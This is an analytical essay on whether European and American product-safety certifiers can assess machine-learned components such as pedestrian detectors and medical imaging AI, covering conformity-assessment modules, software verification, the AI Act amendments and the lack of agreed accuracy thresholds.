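# Whether product-safety certifiers can certify machine-learned components

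## How products are certified and what a learned component changes

Product-safety certification is a check, usually made before sale, that a product meets its legal safety requirements. Depending on the product and the country, a private company, a government agency or the manufacturer itself does the checking. Lifts, pressure vessels, pacemakers and cars are all certified in some form. The methods were developed around products whose behaviour the designers can explain step by step. For example, designers calculate the thickness of a boiler wall and base the burner's control software on written requirements.

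Some products now contain learned components, parts whose behaviour comes from parameters that engineers fitted to data. A car's camera system that recognises pedestrians may contain one, and so may software that marks suspected tumours on a scan. A learned component is usually a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations. Training adjusts the numerical constants in that chain, called weights, until the outputs match a collection of labelled examples well enough. People who work on certification disagree about whether existing certification bodies can assess such components.

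### From law to CE marking

Most European product laws follow a template from the European Parliament and Council's *Decision No 768/2008/EC* (2008). These laws list essential requirements, the results a product must achieve, and generally leave out technical detail. The rules on machinery, for example, require designers to prevent contact with moving parts that could lead to an accident, but they do not specify the distance between a guard and a blade. That distance comes from a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write and the EU cites in its Official Journal. If a manufacturer follows the standard, the product is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Following it is normally voluntary, but a manufacturer who does not must show by other means that the design meets the law.

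The process of showing that a product meets legal requirements is called conformity assessment. Legislators choose the procedure from a set of modules, lettered A to H, that range from least to most stringent, so that it can match the risk. Under Module A, the manufacturer carries out the whole assessment alone. European Accreditation, the association of Europe's national accreditation bodies, notes that manufacturers assess their own products in many cases. For riskier products, the manufacturer must involve a notified body, which is an independent organisation, often a private company, that a member state has designated to assess products under a given law. For example, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which would simplify the rules for medical devices, current law sorts devices into four classes, from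 class I (low risk) to class III (high risk), and the class determines whether a notified body is required. By December 2025 there were 51 notified bodies for medical devices in general and 19 for laboratory diagnostics.

If the product passes, the notified body issues a certificate. The manufacturer then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE marking on the product, thereby taking full responsibility for its compliance. The marking is therefore the manufacturer's own statement, even when a notified body's number appears beside it. National market surveillance authorities can still order a dangerous product off the market, and the European Parliament and Council extended that power to products that meet every legal requirement but turn out to be dangerous.

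Certifiers must also be checked. Each member state has a notifying authority, which designates certifiers for particular products and modules. The preferred evidence of competence is accreditation, a formal attestation by the country's single national accreditation body. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), writing from within the German accreditation body DAkkS, explain in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that accreditors use a family of international standards, with separate standards for organisations that certify products, organisations that audit management systems, inspectors and test laboratories. After a designation, the Commission and the other member states have two weeks to object if the certifier holds an accreditation certificate, and two months if it does not.

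The law also requires the body's staff to have technical knowledge and experience suited to the products they assess. Their pay may not depend on the number of assessments they carry out or on the results. The pay rule addresses a conflict of interest, since the manufacturer pays for the assessment and, as the European Commission explains in its guidance, may choose any body with the right designation. The framework is under review, and the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reports that the Commission's 2026 work programme groups its revision with those of two related laws under the name "European product act".

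A notified body can lawfully assess a product even when no suitable harmonised standard exists, which matters a good deal for new technology. Under some modules the body then decides which tests are appropriate, and under others it must carry out its own examinations to establish whether the manufacturer's solution meets the essential requirement. Either way, the result depends heavily on the judgement of the body's staff.

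### What the assessor examines

A notified body may examine a sample of the product, the technical documentation, or the manufacturer's quality management system. The modules combine these checks in different ways.

In Module B, known as type examination, the body studies a design before mass production starts. It can examine a specimen of the complete product, read the documentation and examine specimens of the critical parts, or read the documentation alone. The documentation contains a description of the product, drawings, a risk analysis, the list of standards applied, design calculations and test reports. Many of those reports come from the manufacturer's laboratory, so an assessor often evaluates tests that others ran.

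Under Module H, the body instead assesses mainly the manufacturer, by auditing its quality management system, the documented procedures by which it designs, tests and makes its products. The audit team visits the premises and must include at least one person with experience of the product technology. It reads the technical file for one model in each product category, mainly to check whether the manufacturer can identify the requirements and carry out the right examinations. The body then conducts periodic audits, and may also visit unannounced and run product tests.

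A learned component changes how much an assessor can learn from product samples, documentation and the quality system. When a factory makes valves, the assessor examines a random sample from each batch to check whether the thousandth valve is like the first. Copies of a software file are identical, so one copy represents the whole production run. But each copy runs in a different situation, and sampling products doesn't cover that variation. The documentation and the quality system therefore matter more, because they record where the training data came from and what the developers did when a test went badly. Yet Jacobs and colleagues point out that several modules, including B, don't require an audit of the quality system.

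### Approval by an authority, review by an agency, and self-certification

Cars enter the European market through a different process, called type approval. A public authority, such as Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority, decides whether a type of vehicle or vehicle system meets the rules. It relies on technical services, which are organisations that carry out tests and audits and report the results. The same inspection groups often work as technical services for cars and as notified bodies for other products, but for cars the public authority grants the approval. The requirements for cars are also usually more specific, and many prescribe a test procedure and a limit value. An approval from one member state is valid in all of them, and the manufacturer must then ensure that production matches the approved type.

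In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices with its own staff. Most low-risk devices need no review before sale. The manufacturer of a typical moderate-risk device shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market, a route called 510(k) after a section of the statute. A new kind of device of low or moderate risk can go through the De Novo procedure. The highest-risk devices need premarket approval, for which the manufacturer must supply evidence that the device itself is safe and effective. The FDA combines the roles that Europe divides among the legislator, the designating authority and the notified body.

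American cars get the least outside scrutiny before sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration writes federal safety standards, and the manufacturer certifies that its vehicles meet them. No federal official approves the design. The agency buys and tests some vehicles, investigates defects and can order recalls. If no federal standard covers a function, as is the case for much of what driving software does, federal law does not require anyone outside the company to examine it before the car goes on sale. The question of certifiers' competence therefore hardly arises for such functions in the United States, at least until something goes wrong.

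### How engineers verify conventional safety software

Ordinary software created a new problem for certifiers when it entered aircraft, trains and medical equipment. Software does not wear out, but one wrong character can cause a failure that testing on typical inputs would never reveal. Certifiers responded by controlling how engineers write software and requiring them to document their work. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, take aviation as the model case, where the standard DO-178 prescribes a fully traceable life cycle for airborne software.

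The work begins with written requirements. A requirement for a car's emergency braking routine might be to apply full braking if an object is in the vehicle's path, the time to collision is under 1.5 seconds and the driver is not steering away. Engineers refine each requirement until a programmer can turn it into code without guessing. They then record two-way links between each requirement and both the lines of code that implement it and the tests that exercise it. This practice, called traceability, helps them find missing functions and code that meets no requirement, which should not be in the product.

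Engineers write tests from the requirements, then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the program ran during testing. The simplest form checks that every statement ran at least once. The most critical aircraft software must reach modified condition/decision coverage, which means showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The braking rule has three conditions and therefore eight combinations of true and false, but four tests are enough. In one, all three conditions are true and the car brakes. In each of the other three, a different condition is false and the car does not brake. If part of the program never runs, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the program contains unneeded code.

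Engineers must produce more of this evidence when a failure could do more harm. For a safety-critical aviation function such as flight control, Levy and Perl cite a target failure probability of no more than one in a billion per hour of operation. That target applies to the aircraft function, and nobody measures it for the software because doing so would take a billion hours of flying. Instead, engineers assign the software an assurance level and trust that the practices required at that level keep serious errors out. Standards for cars and industrial controls work similarly, while the main standard for medical device software includes traceability but doesn't require a coverage figure.

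Levy and Perl add that no commercial aircraft crash on record has been attributed to a failure in software certified under DO-178. The claim depends on what counts as a software failure. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, flight-control software pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor, as its designers had specified. Verification establishes only that a program meets its requirements. For learned components, determining whether the requirements are right is harder than verifying that the program meets them.

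### A network that finds pedestrians

A neural network could supply the information for the braking routine's first condition, an object in the vehicle's path. It would take in a camera image and return a rectangle around each person it detects. The rest of the routine would still be ordinary code, which engineers can verify as before.

The first difficulty is refining the requirements. "Detect every pedestrian within 40 metres" is a reasonable requirement for the car, but no engineer can turn it into instructions about pixels, which is why the developers used a network. They collect images, have people draw rectangles around the pedestrians, and train the network on the result. The data set therefore serves as part of the specification. The labelling instructions determine whether someone pushing a bicycle or half hidden behind a van counts as a pedestrian, and a careless label is an error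 in the specification itself. If the images include nobody in a wheelchair, the network is trained without any examples of a group that the written requirement covers.

An assessor can trace the requirement about wheelchair users to a set of training images, and from there to a set of test results, but not to the weights that implement it. One modest layer of an image network, with 64 input channels, 64 output channels and a filter three pixels square, has 36,864 weights, and no single weight corresponds to wheelchair users. A reviewer who reads them all cannot tell which requirement they serve, or find a function that nobody asked for, such as a tendency to respond to pavements instead of people.

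Structural coverage also fails, because it becomes too easy to achieve. The program that runs the network consists of a few loops that multiply and add. One photograph of an empty road will execute practically every statement in it, so the engineers can report full statement coverage without knowing whether the system detects people. They could instead count the on-off states of the network's internal units, but a thousand units allow up to 2<sup>1000</sup> combinations, and no combination corresponds to a requirement. A high count would therefore not mean what high coverage means for ordinary code.

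Developers can still measure the network's error rate by testing it on images that were not used in training. If the braking logic fails one of its four tests, the engineers find the mistake and correct it, but even a good detector will miss some pedestrians in any large test, and the developers will release it with those misses on record. Somebody therefore has to decide which error rate is acceptable, and over what mixture of weather, light and clothing. Levy and Perl argue that none of the major AI regulatory frameworks sets such a figure, and they want a public authority to set one before any testing starts. It is also hard to know how far a measured rate holds for images outside the test set, since there are about 10<sup>740,000</sup> possible greyscale images of even a small size, 640 by 480 pixels.

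When a component is learned, the assessor no longer has an independent written account of what it should do that is detailed enough to compare with the implementation piece by piece. Levy and Perl instead contrast deterministic code with statistical inference, which is slightly off because a trained network in a car is normally deterministic too. The same image gives the same output, apart from small rounding differences between processors.

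### Frozen models and models that go on learning

The detector just described is a frozen model, meaning that its weights stay fixed after release, so every car has the same network that the assessor examined. A continually learning model keeps adjusting its weights in use, for example from the driver's corrections. Its certificate describes the model as it was on the day of assessment, and after some months there may be no copy left in that state. Two copies sold on the same day will also become different from each other, so one copy can no longer represent the rest.

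Jacobs and colleagues argue that a one-time inspection is inconclusive for continually learning systems and for "black-box" systems, whose workings are hard to interpret. In their view, the assessor must also examine how the organisation handles changing behaviour and unforeseen events, and must keep the system under surveillance in operation. The argument is strongest for continual learning, because the system itself changes after inspection. With a frozen model, the difficulty is predicting how well it will perform as its surroundings change. Its accuracy can fall when a hospital buys a new scanner or electric scooters become common on the streets, even though its weights stay the same.

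A common practice between the two is to retrain the model at the factory and release a new frozen version. Existing law covers this under Module B, which requires the manufacturer to tell the notified body about every modification that may affect compliance and to get additional approval for it. This procedure suits a product that changes every few years better than one the manufacturer wants to retrain every month.

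Whether a product needs third-party assessment can also depend on whether its learned component is frozen or self-evolving. Jacobs and colleagues cite the EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023, which requires such assessment for machinery whose safety functions rely on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". On a narrow reading, a frozen network that does the same job does not meet that description.

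### Certifying a component and certifying a product

Certifiers mostly approve whole products, such as cars, scanners and lifts, which can make their task easier than the pedestrian example suggests. A detector that misses one person in fifty may be acceptable in a delivery robot that moves at walking pace and has a bumper that cuts the motor on contact, while a much better detector may be unacceptable in a car at motorway speed with no other safeguard. If the rest of the design limits the harm, the assessor can approve the product while knowing fairly little about the network, but if only the network can prevent an accident, certifying the product amounts to certifying the network.

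Suppliers would like a certificate for the component alone, because they sell the same part to many manufacturers. European law already provides for this with some mechanical parts, such as the safety components of lifts. A safety brake for a lift has a rated load and speed, and its buyer can check that the lift stays within them. A pedestrian detector is much harder to rate in this way. Engineers who have tested one behind the windscreen of a small car do not know how well it works from the cab of a lorry, where people appear from a steeper angle.

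*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which amended the EU's AI Act, explains that an AI system fulfils a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Being part of a regulated product is not enough, and systems meant only for convenience or efficiency do not qualify. For example, a network that keeps lift doors open when it detects someone in the doorway has a safety function, but the same network has none if the lift company uses it only to count waiting passengers and shorten queues. The classification therefore depends largely on the provider's stated purpose, which helps determine whether the AI Act's rules on outside assessment apply.

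### Four conditions

A certifier can certify learned components only if it has suitable methods, staff, standards and legal powers. The methods are tests, analyses or audits whose results justify a conclusion about safety. The staff must be able to apply these methods and notice when a manufacturer's evidence is weak. The standards must state what to measure and what counts as enough; without them, two certifiers may judge the same network differently. The legal powers are a designation that covers the product, access to the data and the model, and the right to refuse or withdraw a certificate.

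Certifying a learned component requires skilled staff, legal powers, agreed standards and methods for producing evidence, and a certifier can have some of these without the others. A notified body may employ excellent machine-learning engineers but not be designated to assess a particular product. It may also be designated but have no agreed standard to apply. This is close to the position the European Parliament and Council described in July 2026, when they acknowledged delays both in the standards for high-risk AI systems and in the national arrangements for assessing them. Recruitment, committee work and legislation can in time supply staff, standards and powers, but not necessarily methods. A standard can require evidence that a network will detect pedestrians reliably on roads it has never encountered, without establishing that anyone knows how to produce that evidence.

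## The case that existing bodies can certify learned components

The main supporters of this view are the certifiers themselves. They answer doubts about methods by noting that notified bodies have for years assessed medical software that contains trained models. In *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), Team-NB, the association of European notified bodies for medical devices, expects the remaining difficulties to be "of administrative and legal nature", because certifiers and manufacturers already have the technical experience. The supporters argue mostly from medical devices, and parts of their reasoning apply poorly to cars.

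### Certifying a product for a stated use

A certificate for a medical device covers an intended purpose, which is the manufacturer's statement of what the device does, who uses it and for which patients. Manis (2026), in *Dispositivi medici che utilizzano l'intelligenza artificiale*, observes that the EU's Medical Device Regulation relies solely on this declared purpose, while the AI Act is designed differently. Certifiers argue that an assessor must judge whether the device does its stated job well enough and whether the manufacturer has controlled the risks, and that neither judgement requires explaining every weight in the model.

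Suppose a program that looks for bleeding in brain scans finds 95% of bleeds and wrongly flags 10% of scans without one. In an emergency department where 100 of every 1,000 scans show a bleed, it flags 185, 95 of them correctly. In a clinic where only 10 of every 1,000 scans show a bleed, the same program, with identical weights, flags about 109, only 9 or 10 of them correctly. Whether the program is good enough depends on the setting and on what doctors do after it flags a scan, and an assessor can work that out from test results without inspecting the network's internals.

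The notified bodies wrote this approach into a questionnaire for manufacturers, *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Devices* (2024), by Team-NB and IG-NB, the alliance of German notified bodies for medical devices. They write that "the focus of the assessment results from the intended use", and their requirements apply to the manufacturer's processes instead of the product. Manufacturers must derive accuracy targets from the intended use, report results separately for different patient groups, and explain who labelled the data and how they checked the labels. They must also determine the limits of safe operation and find out whether users trust the output blindly.

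Opacity still counts against a product under this scheme. A manufacturer has to compare its model with methods that don't use AI, show that the clinical benefit outweighs any added risk, and explain why it did not choose a simpler, more interpretable model. The bodies thus treat opacity as one risk among others. Some evidence supports not ranking it higher. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (2024) reports that clinicians using models that highlight explainability seem less able to spot and correct major errors, perhaps because the explanations make them overconfident.

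The argument depends on a precise statement of intended use, which manufacturers often do not write. *Artificial intelligence for cardiac imaging is ready for widespread clinical use* (2025), a published debate, cites research that found 132 of 139 intended-use statements incomplete. Many left out the patient population or the setting. An assessor who accepts such a statement has nothing to compare the test data with, and cannot distinguish the emergency department from the clinic in the example above. Certification bodies can fix this by rejecting vague statements. This is harder for cars, because the intended use of a pedestrian detector covers almost anything that can happen on a road.

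### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and researchers still cannot fully explain why lithium stabilises mood. The argument is that if trials can justify a drug whose mechanism nobody understands, they can justify a neural network too. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* (2023), which advises doctors against straightforward uses of unexplained AI, treats this as the best objection to its position.

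A plausible mechanism can also mislead. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies because a theory of how breast cancer spreads favoured removing as much tissue as possible, and it took trials to show that smaller operations worked as well. Clinicians also often work without a full explanation. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025), a review of the arguments, cites estimates that up to two-thirds of patients get no biomedical explanation for at least one of their symptoms. It concludes that the case for requiring explanations fails where a human makes the final decision, since clinicians can appraise a model's output as they appraise other empirical findings.

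The analogy holds well for outcome trials. Researchers could randomly assign emergency departments to read brain scans with or without the program, then count missed bleeds, unnecessary treatments and deaths. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in everything else, so a difference in outcomes is evidence about the program even if no one understands how it works. But few manufacturers have evidence close to this standard. *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging and clinical decision support* (2026) reports that most AI devices cleared by the FDA relied on retrospective studies, which use records collected earlier, and that fewer than one in five had an evaluation that was prospective or covered several sites. The comparison with lithium is therefore a weak defense of most of these devices, because they never went through the kind of trial that supports lithium's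 use.

Even a good trial gives a hospital weaker evidence about software than about a drug. A lithium tablet bought this year contains the same compound as one from the trial, but a manufacturer can release a new version of a program overnight. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (2024) explains that a drug's effects vary mainly because patients differ, while an AI system's performance also depends on the operating environment, the clinical workflow and the other computer systems it connects to. A network tested at three hospitals may perform differently at a fourth if technicians there position patients differently or use another make of scanner, because its inputs will differ from those in the trial.

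The review of explainability limits its conclusion to systems with a human in the loop. It finds the objections to fully autonomous black boxes compelling, though on grounds of fundamental rights and procedural fairness. Emergency braking adds a safety reason for the same limit, because a driver with a second and a half before a collision cannot review the network's output the way a radiologist can look again at a flagged scan.

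### Testing a frozen model

Device assessment has traditionally depended on getting the same result under the same conditions, as the law firm Hogan Lovells notes in *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU*. A frozen model meets that requirement because its outputs stay the same from one test to the next. If it finds 950 of 1,000 bleeds in scans not used in training, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate is about 93.6% to 96.4%. Engineers use much the same formula to estimate the failure rate of a batch of valves.

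Regulators outside Europe rely on the same property. *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* (2026) explains that China's medical products regulator requires manufacturers to lock the algorithm so that identical inputs produce identical results.

European certifiers mostly do not claim that they can certify models that go on learning. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) reported that the German notified bodies considered such models uncertifiable in principle. But a year later, Team-NB and IG-NB said that devices with these models are not "certifiable" unless the manufacturer takes measures to keep them operating safely within the range it has validated.

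Certifiers can be strict about what counts as the same model. In *Interplay of Medical Devices and AI* (2025), Doerge and Pérez Ruiz, two specialists from the British certification group BSI, consider a program that marks suspected brain haemorrhages on CT scans. The manufacturer wants permission in advance to retrain the network and change its architecture, provided that each new version performs at least as well as the original. Doerge and Pérez Ruiz answer that a new architecture needs a new certificate. They add that a retrained model has to pass every benchmark the original passed, including those for robustness, cybersecurity and unwanted bias, because accuracy alone is too narrow a test.

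According to *Diverging regulatory DNA in adaptive medical AI* (2026), traditional device law assumes that a manufacturer can validate safety at a fixed moment and that performance then stays stable. Freezing a model's weights gives the assessor a fixed moment but not stable performance, because a hospital's scans can change and the margin of 1.4 points applies only to scans drawn from the same sources as the test set. Team-NB and IG-NB therefore require a plan for monitoring after sale, in which the manufacturer checks whether data from the field still resemble the training data, so part of the evidence for safety is collected after the certificate is issued.

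The comparison with other products has a second weakness. An engineer who tests a valve at several pressures can usually rely on physics to predict how it will behave at the pressures in between. Tests of a network don't support the same inference, because an attacker can sometimes change its answer by altering the input very slightly. In their own questionnaire, the certifiers' groups Team-NB and IG-NB warn that such attacks exploit weaknesses that are inherent in the algorithms and hard or impossible for developers to fix.

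A certifier may never test a frozen model itself, even though such a model can be very well suited to testing. Team-NB acknowledges that notified bodies have no easy, guaranteed way to get test data independent of the manufacturer's, and that European rules for sharing health data will come too late to solve this before the AI Act's requirements apply. By default, its members would continue to examine documents and quality systems, with extra tests only where necessary.

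### Extending a designation instead of starting again

A notified body for medical devices may need a further designation under the AI Act before it can assess AI systems. BSI (2026), responding to the European Commission's proposed amendments to the Act, accepts this but wants authorities to treat the further designation as "scope extension, not as a full re-designation". It argues that existing bodies have already demonstrated independence, impartiality, integrity, sound governance and documented procedures, so authorities should take these as a baseline and examine only the additional competence that AI requires, such as the ability to assess training and test data.

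A new firm of machine-learning engineers could probably learn to test a network within months. It would take much longer to learn how to audit a factory, to understand the consequences of a false alarm in an intensive care unit, and to establish rules under which its staff will refuse a certificate to a paying client. If that is right, bringing engineers into an established certifier is quicker than building a new one.

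A medical notified body's designation lists codes for the technologies it may assess. Team-NB proposes extending the existing software codes to cover the AI Act's requirements. BVMed's *Simplification* (2025), a paper from an association of German device manufacturers, says almost all of the 51 medical notified bodies hold authorisation for those codes. The extension would make plenty of bodies available quickly. But because nearly every body holds the codes, they do little to identify which bodies employ people who understand neural networks.

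BSI acknowledges that when authorities designated bodies under the Medical Device Regulation, they looked for "staff competent to assess medical devices, not AI-specific risks or systems". It also says that assessment under the AI Act differs significantly from assessment under older product laws, and that existing designations do not fully address areas such as data governance, bias, logging and human oversight. This is in tension with Team-NB's expectation that the difficulties would be mainly administrative and legal. In BSI (2023), the company had already told manufacturers that notified bodies would need AI specialists, and laboratory facilities to test data sets and models when a manufacturer's evidence was unsatisfactory.

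BSI has since put some of this in place. Its review teams include an AI specialist alongside the technical and clinical reviewers, and Doerge and Pérez Ruiz say an initial AI review usually takes two days. They list the weaknesses that come up in certification: poorly validated data, untested bias, missing plans for failures in use, and too little evidence that a model's clinical performance will generalise. This list suggests that reviewers with sector experience do recognise inadequate files, which supports the case for the certifiers. Two days is enough to read a file closely but probably too little to repeat its main experiments.

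An assessor's independence is of little use if they don't notice that scans from the same patient appear in both the training set and the test set, which makes a model look more accurate than it is. Christian Espinosa, who runs a company that advises device manufacturers on cybersecurity, told the trade publication Medical Device Network that it may be "overly presumptuous" to assume notified bodies are ready to evaluate medical AI. He expects more specialised bodies to appear, and mentions one that has decided to take on only software and AI. Such a body would still need designation and all the institutional safeguards BSI describes, so his prediction casts more doubt on whether general certifiers will acquire the skill than on the argument itself.

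### One procedure for two laws

Supporters also want a single assessment to cover both the device rules and the AI Act. In *Impact of the AI-act on your medical device*, the certifier Kiwa reads the official guidance as calling for one technical file and one quality management system. With a single assessment, the manufacturer avoids paying for the same examination twice. It may also be safer, because a reviewer who sees the network, the alarm it triggers and the clinical evidence together can judge whether one compensates for the weaknesses of another.

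In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving the assessment of medical AI entirely into device law. Commenting on the proposal, Alexey Shiryaev, who directs medical device certification at the Norwegian certifier DNV, told Medical Device Network that closer alignment of device law and the AI Act was a "real opportunity" to work within a more unified framework. He conceded that standards were still emerging and that notified bodies' capacity was already stretched. EU legislators reached a different deal on 7 May 2026, which according to Taylor Wessing kept these devices under the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems.

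Team-NB replied that the deal did not change the form of assessment, and that an integrated procedure "is and remains" what the Act provides for. It considers its members technically capable, but doubted that they would be legally able to do the work in time. It said that medical bodies might need an entirely new designation after all, and that the process might not begin until early 2027. That would leave less than two years to designate the bodies and assess the devices before the deadline of 2 August 2028. If policy did not change, Team-NB expected bottlenecks and "a failed implementation" of the Act for medical devices.

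### What the certifiers stand to gain

BSI, DNV and Team-NB all have a commercial interest in the answer. BSI's paper on the amendments ends with an invitation for manufacturers to get in touch, and its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Medical Devices (MD)* advertises BSI's assessments of AI devices. DNV runs two notified bodies and counts more than 2,000 device manufacturers as customers. Team-NB represents notified bodies, and its *Contribution to the Call for Evidence* (2025) says they are "already certifying AI applications" and asks for rules to reimburse their extra costs. A lighter designation process would save established bodies money and give them a head start over new competitors.

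Certifiers sometimes have an interest in stricter rules. The Commission's proposal would have stopped notified bodies from examining data sets for products such as medical devices. BSI asked legislators to restore that power, warning that bias and gaps in the data might otherwise go undetected. On 3 December 2026 the TÜV-Verband, which represents Germany's TÜV inspection companies, objected to a reform of medical device law, saying that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could endanger patients. More checks give certifiers more paid work, but they also make it easier to find a bad model.

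Stephen Gilbert, a professor of medical device regulatory science in Dresden who does not sell certificates, supports part of the case. He told Medical Device Network that the two laws' requirements differ fairly little, and that the delay came more from designating the notified bodies than from any lack of readiness on their part. His evidence for the small difference is that responsible manufacturers were already doing most of what the AI Act requires, but this does not show how well an assessor can recognise an irresponsible one. Certifiers could measure that by planting errors in technical files and counting how many their reviewers catch. The position papers from BSI and Team-NB cite long experience but give no such figures.

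## The case that they cannot, or cannot yet

Critics make two objections, often without separating them. The first is that the legal procedures do not fit learned components, so a competent assessor examines the wrong things or never sees the product. The second is that there is no accepted method for showing that a learned component is safe, so even an assessor with every legal power would be unsure what to do. The EU amended the procedures in July 2026, which partly fixed the first problem, but legal amendments cannot solve the second.

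### Procedures borrowed from other product laws

The fullest account of the misfit comes from within the accreditation system. In a July 2026 article, Jacobs and colleagues recorded which assessment procedures each product law the AI Act refers to allows for each kind of product. The Act has its own thorough outside assessment, in which a notified body audits the provider's quality management system, examines the technical documentation and monitors the provider afterwards. But this assessment is compulsory only for biometric systems, such as face recognition, whose providers have not fully applied harmonised standards. For AI in a lift, a toy or a medical device, the Act uses the procedure in that product's own law, and legislators wrote most of those laws without AI in mind.

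The Act relies on a product's own law to determine whether an outsider must assess the AI in it. AI in a regulated product is high-risk only if it is a safety component or the product itself, and the product's own law requires a third-party assessment. European law lets the maker of a jet ski assess its design and construction without a third party, although separate rules cover noise and exhaust. Suppose the maker adds a network that cuts the engine when it detects a swimmer ahead. Missing a swimmer may kill someone, and a false alarm at speed could throw the rider off, but adding the network doesn't change the jet ski's class. The network would therefore probably not count as high-risk, and the Act's requirements on data, accuracy and robustness would not apply to it.

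Jacobs and colleagues find this surprising because, according to the Act's own preamble, machines and medical devices containing AI might present risks that the older laws do not address. The Machinery Regulation's rule on self-evolving machine learning partly solves the problem, but most of the other laws have no such rule.

They most want to close the gap for custom-made medical devices. Device law requires no third-party assessment of a device made for one patient, unless it is a class III implant. Their example is custom-made software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment where a mistake could kill. Such software is class III but is not an implant, so no notified body examines it. Because no outside assessment is required, the Act's high-risk requirements do not apply to the AI either. The gap may be small in practice, because few developers train a network for a single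 patient, but personalised medicine could widen it.

### Modules without a quality audit

Where a product's law does require a notified body, the module determines what the body examines. Jacobs and colleagues point to four modules, B, C, F and G, that include no audit or surveillance of the quality management system:

- Module B, the type examination, covers only the design, so the manufacturer has to combine it with a module for production.
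- Module C covers production and leaves it to the manufacturer, who checks and declares that each product matches the approved type.
- Module F also covers production, but here the notified body tests the finished products, either every one or a random sample, against the approved type.
- Module G is for single items. The body examines and tests the individual product against the legal requirements.

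Suppose an airbag vest for motorcyclists uses a small neural network to decide from motion sensors whether the rider is falling. The vest would belong to the middle of the three risk categories for protective equipment, for which the law prescribes Module B followed by Module C. Under Module B, the notified body studies a specimen and the technical file, and perhaps watches the vest inflate in staged falls. Under Module C, the maker promises that every later vest will match the specimen. This works well for stitching and gas cartridges, which can go wrong in the factory on any day, but copying a network hardly ever goes wrong. Mistakes are more likely when the maker collects recordings of falls for training, or when riders report vests that failed to inflate and someone has to decide whether to retrain the network. Neither module requires the notified body to audit how the maker collects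 the recordings or makes that decision.

A quality audit is also limited, because an auditor can find out whether the maker investigates complaints but not whether the vest inflates when a rider slides on wet cobbles. Jacobs and colleagues therefore want both kinds of assessment. They criticised the European Commission's proposal to amend the Act because it would have made the quality audit compulsory but deleted the clause that requires a check of the technical documentation and allows the notified body to run tests. Under Module H, where the body mainly audits the company, a manufacturer could then have obtained a certificate without any compulsory outside examination of the AI system itself.

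They mostly criticise the procedures rather than the certifiers. They compared the accreditation standards that apply to the various modules and judged them well suited to AI. The standard for product certifiers covers both technical and organisational matters, and where a body needs only the standard for management-system auditors, an extra rule demands product knowledge. They write in a personal capacity but work for an organisation that accredits certifiers, so they are judging their own trade. Their judgement is also about written requirements, and a body with proven knowledge of lifts can still employ nobody who would notice a badly built test set.

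### What the July 2026 amendment leaves open

The journal accepted the article in March 2026 and published it on 17 July, ten days before the amended law took effect. The European Parliament and Council added the quality audit and the later surveillance to the assessment of AI in most regulated products, and kept the documentation check that the Commission had wanted to drop. The maker of the airbag vest would therefore have to undergo an audit and further visits. The duty begins on 2 August 2028, and models lawfully on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly.

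The amendment addresses the complaint about modules but not the one about risk classes. A product whose own law never requires a notified body still falls outside the high-risk category, so the jet ski and the custom-made software remain outside it. Some manufacturers may also still avoid a notified body by following harmonised standards, provided those standards also cover the AI Act's requirements.

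Parts of the new duty may also be narrowed before it takes effect. The European Parliament and Council moved machinery out of this regime and told the Commission to write corresponding requirements into machinery law. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where other product laws already protect people equally well, so that manufacturers can be released from particular obligations under the Act, which may include those on quality management.

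Medical devices may no longer have to meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements, because the Commission's proposal to move medical AI into device law is still under consideration. *AI in Medicine*, from the Petrie-Flom Center, a health-law centre at Harvard, explains that the proposal would remove those requirements but let the Commission adopt specific rules later. The European Parliament's public health committee largely retained the proposal, according to *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* from RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals. The TÜV-Verband objected to exemptions from the AI Act after the committee had finished, which suggests that the committee kept the exemption. Little might be lost in practice, because the main assessment route in device law already combines a quality audit with a review of the technical documentation.

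### The missing method

Even with a perfect procedure, the file, the model and permission to test, an assessor would still need to know how good the network has to be. The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and it requires providers to test against thresholds that they choose themselves in advance. As usual in European product law, the details are left to harmonised standards, which are late. In the meantime, an assessor can check that the manufacturer picked a measure, set a target, ran a test and recorded it all. The critics conclude that a certificate issued on this basis attests mainly to the paperwork.

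Levy and Perl give the sharpest recent version of the argument. Besides the missing figure for acceptable risk, they object that the European, American and Chinese approaches all assume someone can assess a system's risk before deployment, but provide no technical way to do it. Current practice mixes the value judgement of setting an acceptable failure rate with the engineering task of checking whether a product meets it. Levy and Perl separate the two and propose a statistical test for the second.

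Their evidence that present methods fail comes mostly from chatbots. They cite experiments in which small changes of wording made leading language models switch between refusing and obeying harmful requests at rates of 5 to 20 percent, and they infer that relying on benchmark scores can lead to certifying unsafe systems. This is a good reason to distrust benchmarks for chatbots, which have to handle anything a user types. It is weaker evidence about an airbag vest, whose network receives a few sensor readings and returns one of two answers.

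Researchers studying other aspects of the Act have found much the same gap. *It's complicated* (2025), a study of the Act's provisions on discrimination, notes that the Act sets requirements for conformity assessments without prescribing what the assessments contain. Standards cannot always fill this gap. According to the study, if the Act requires discrimination tests only on a system's input data, a standard cannot necessarily require them on its outputs.

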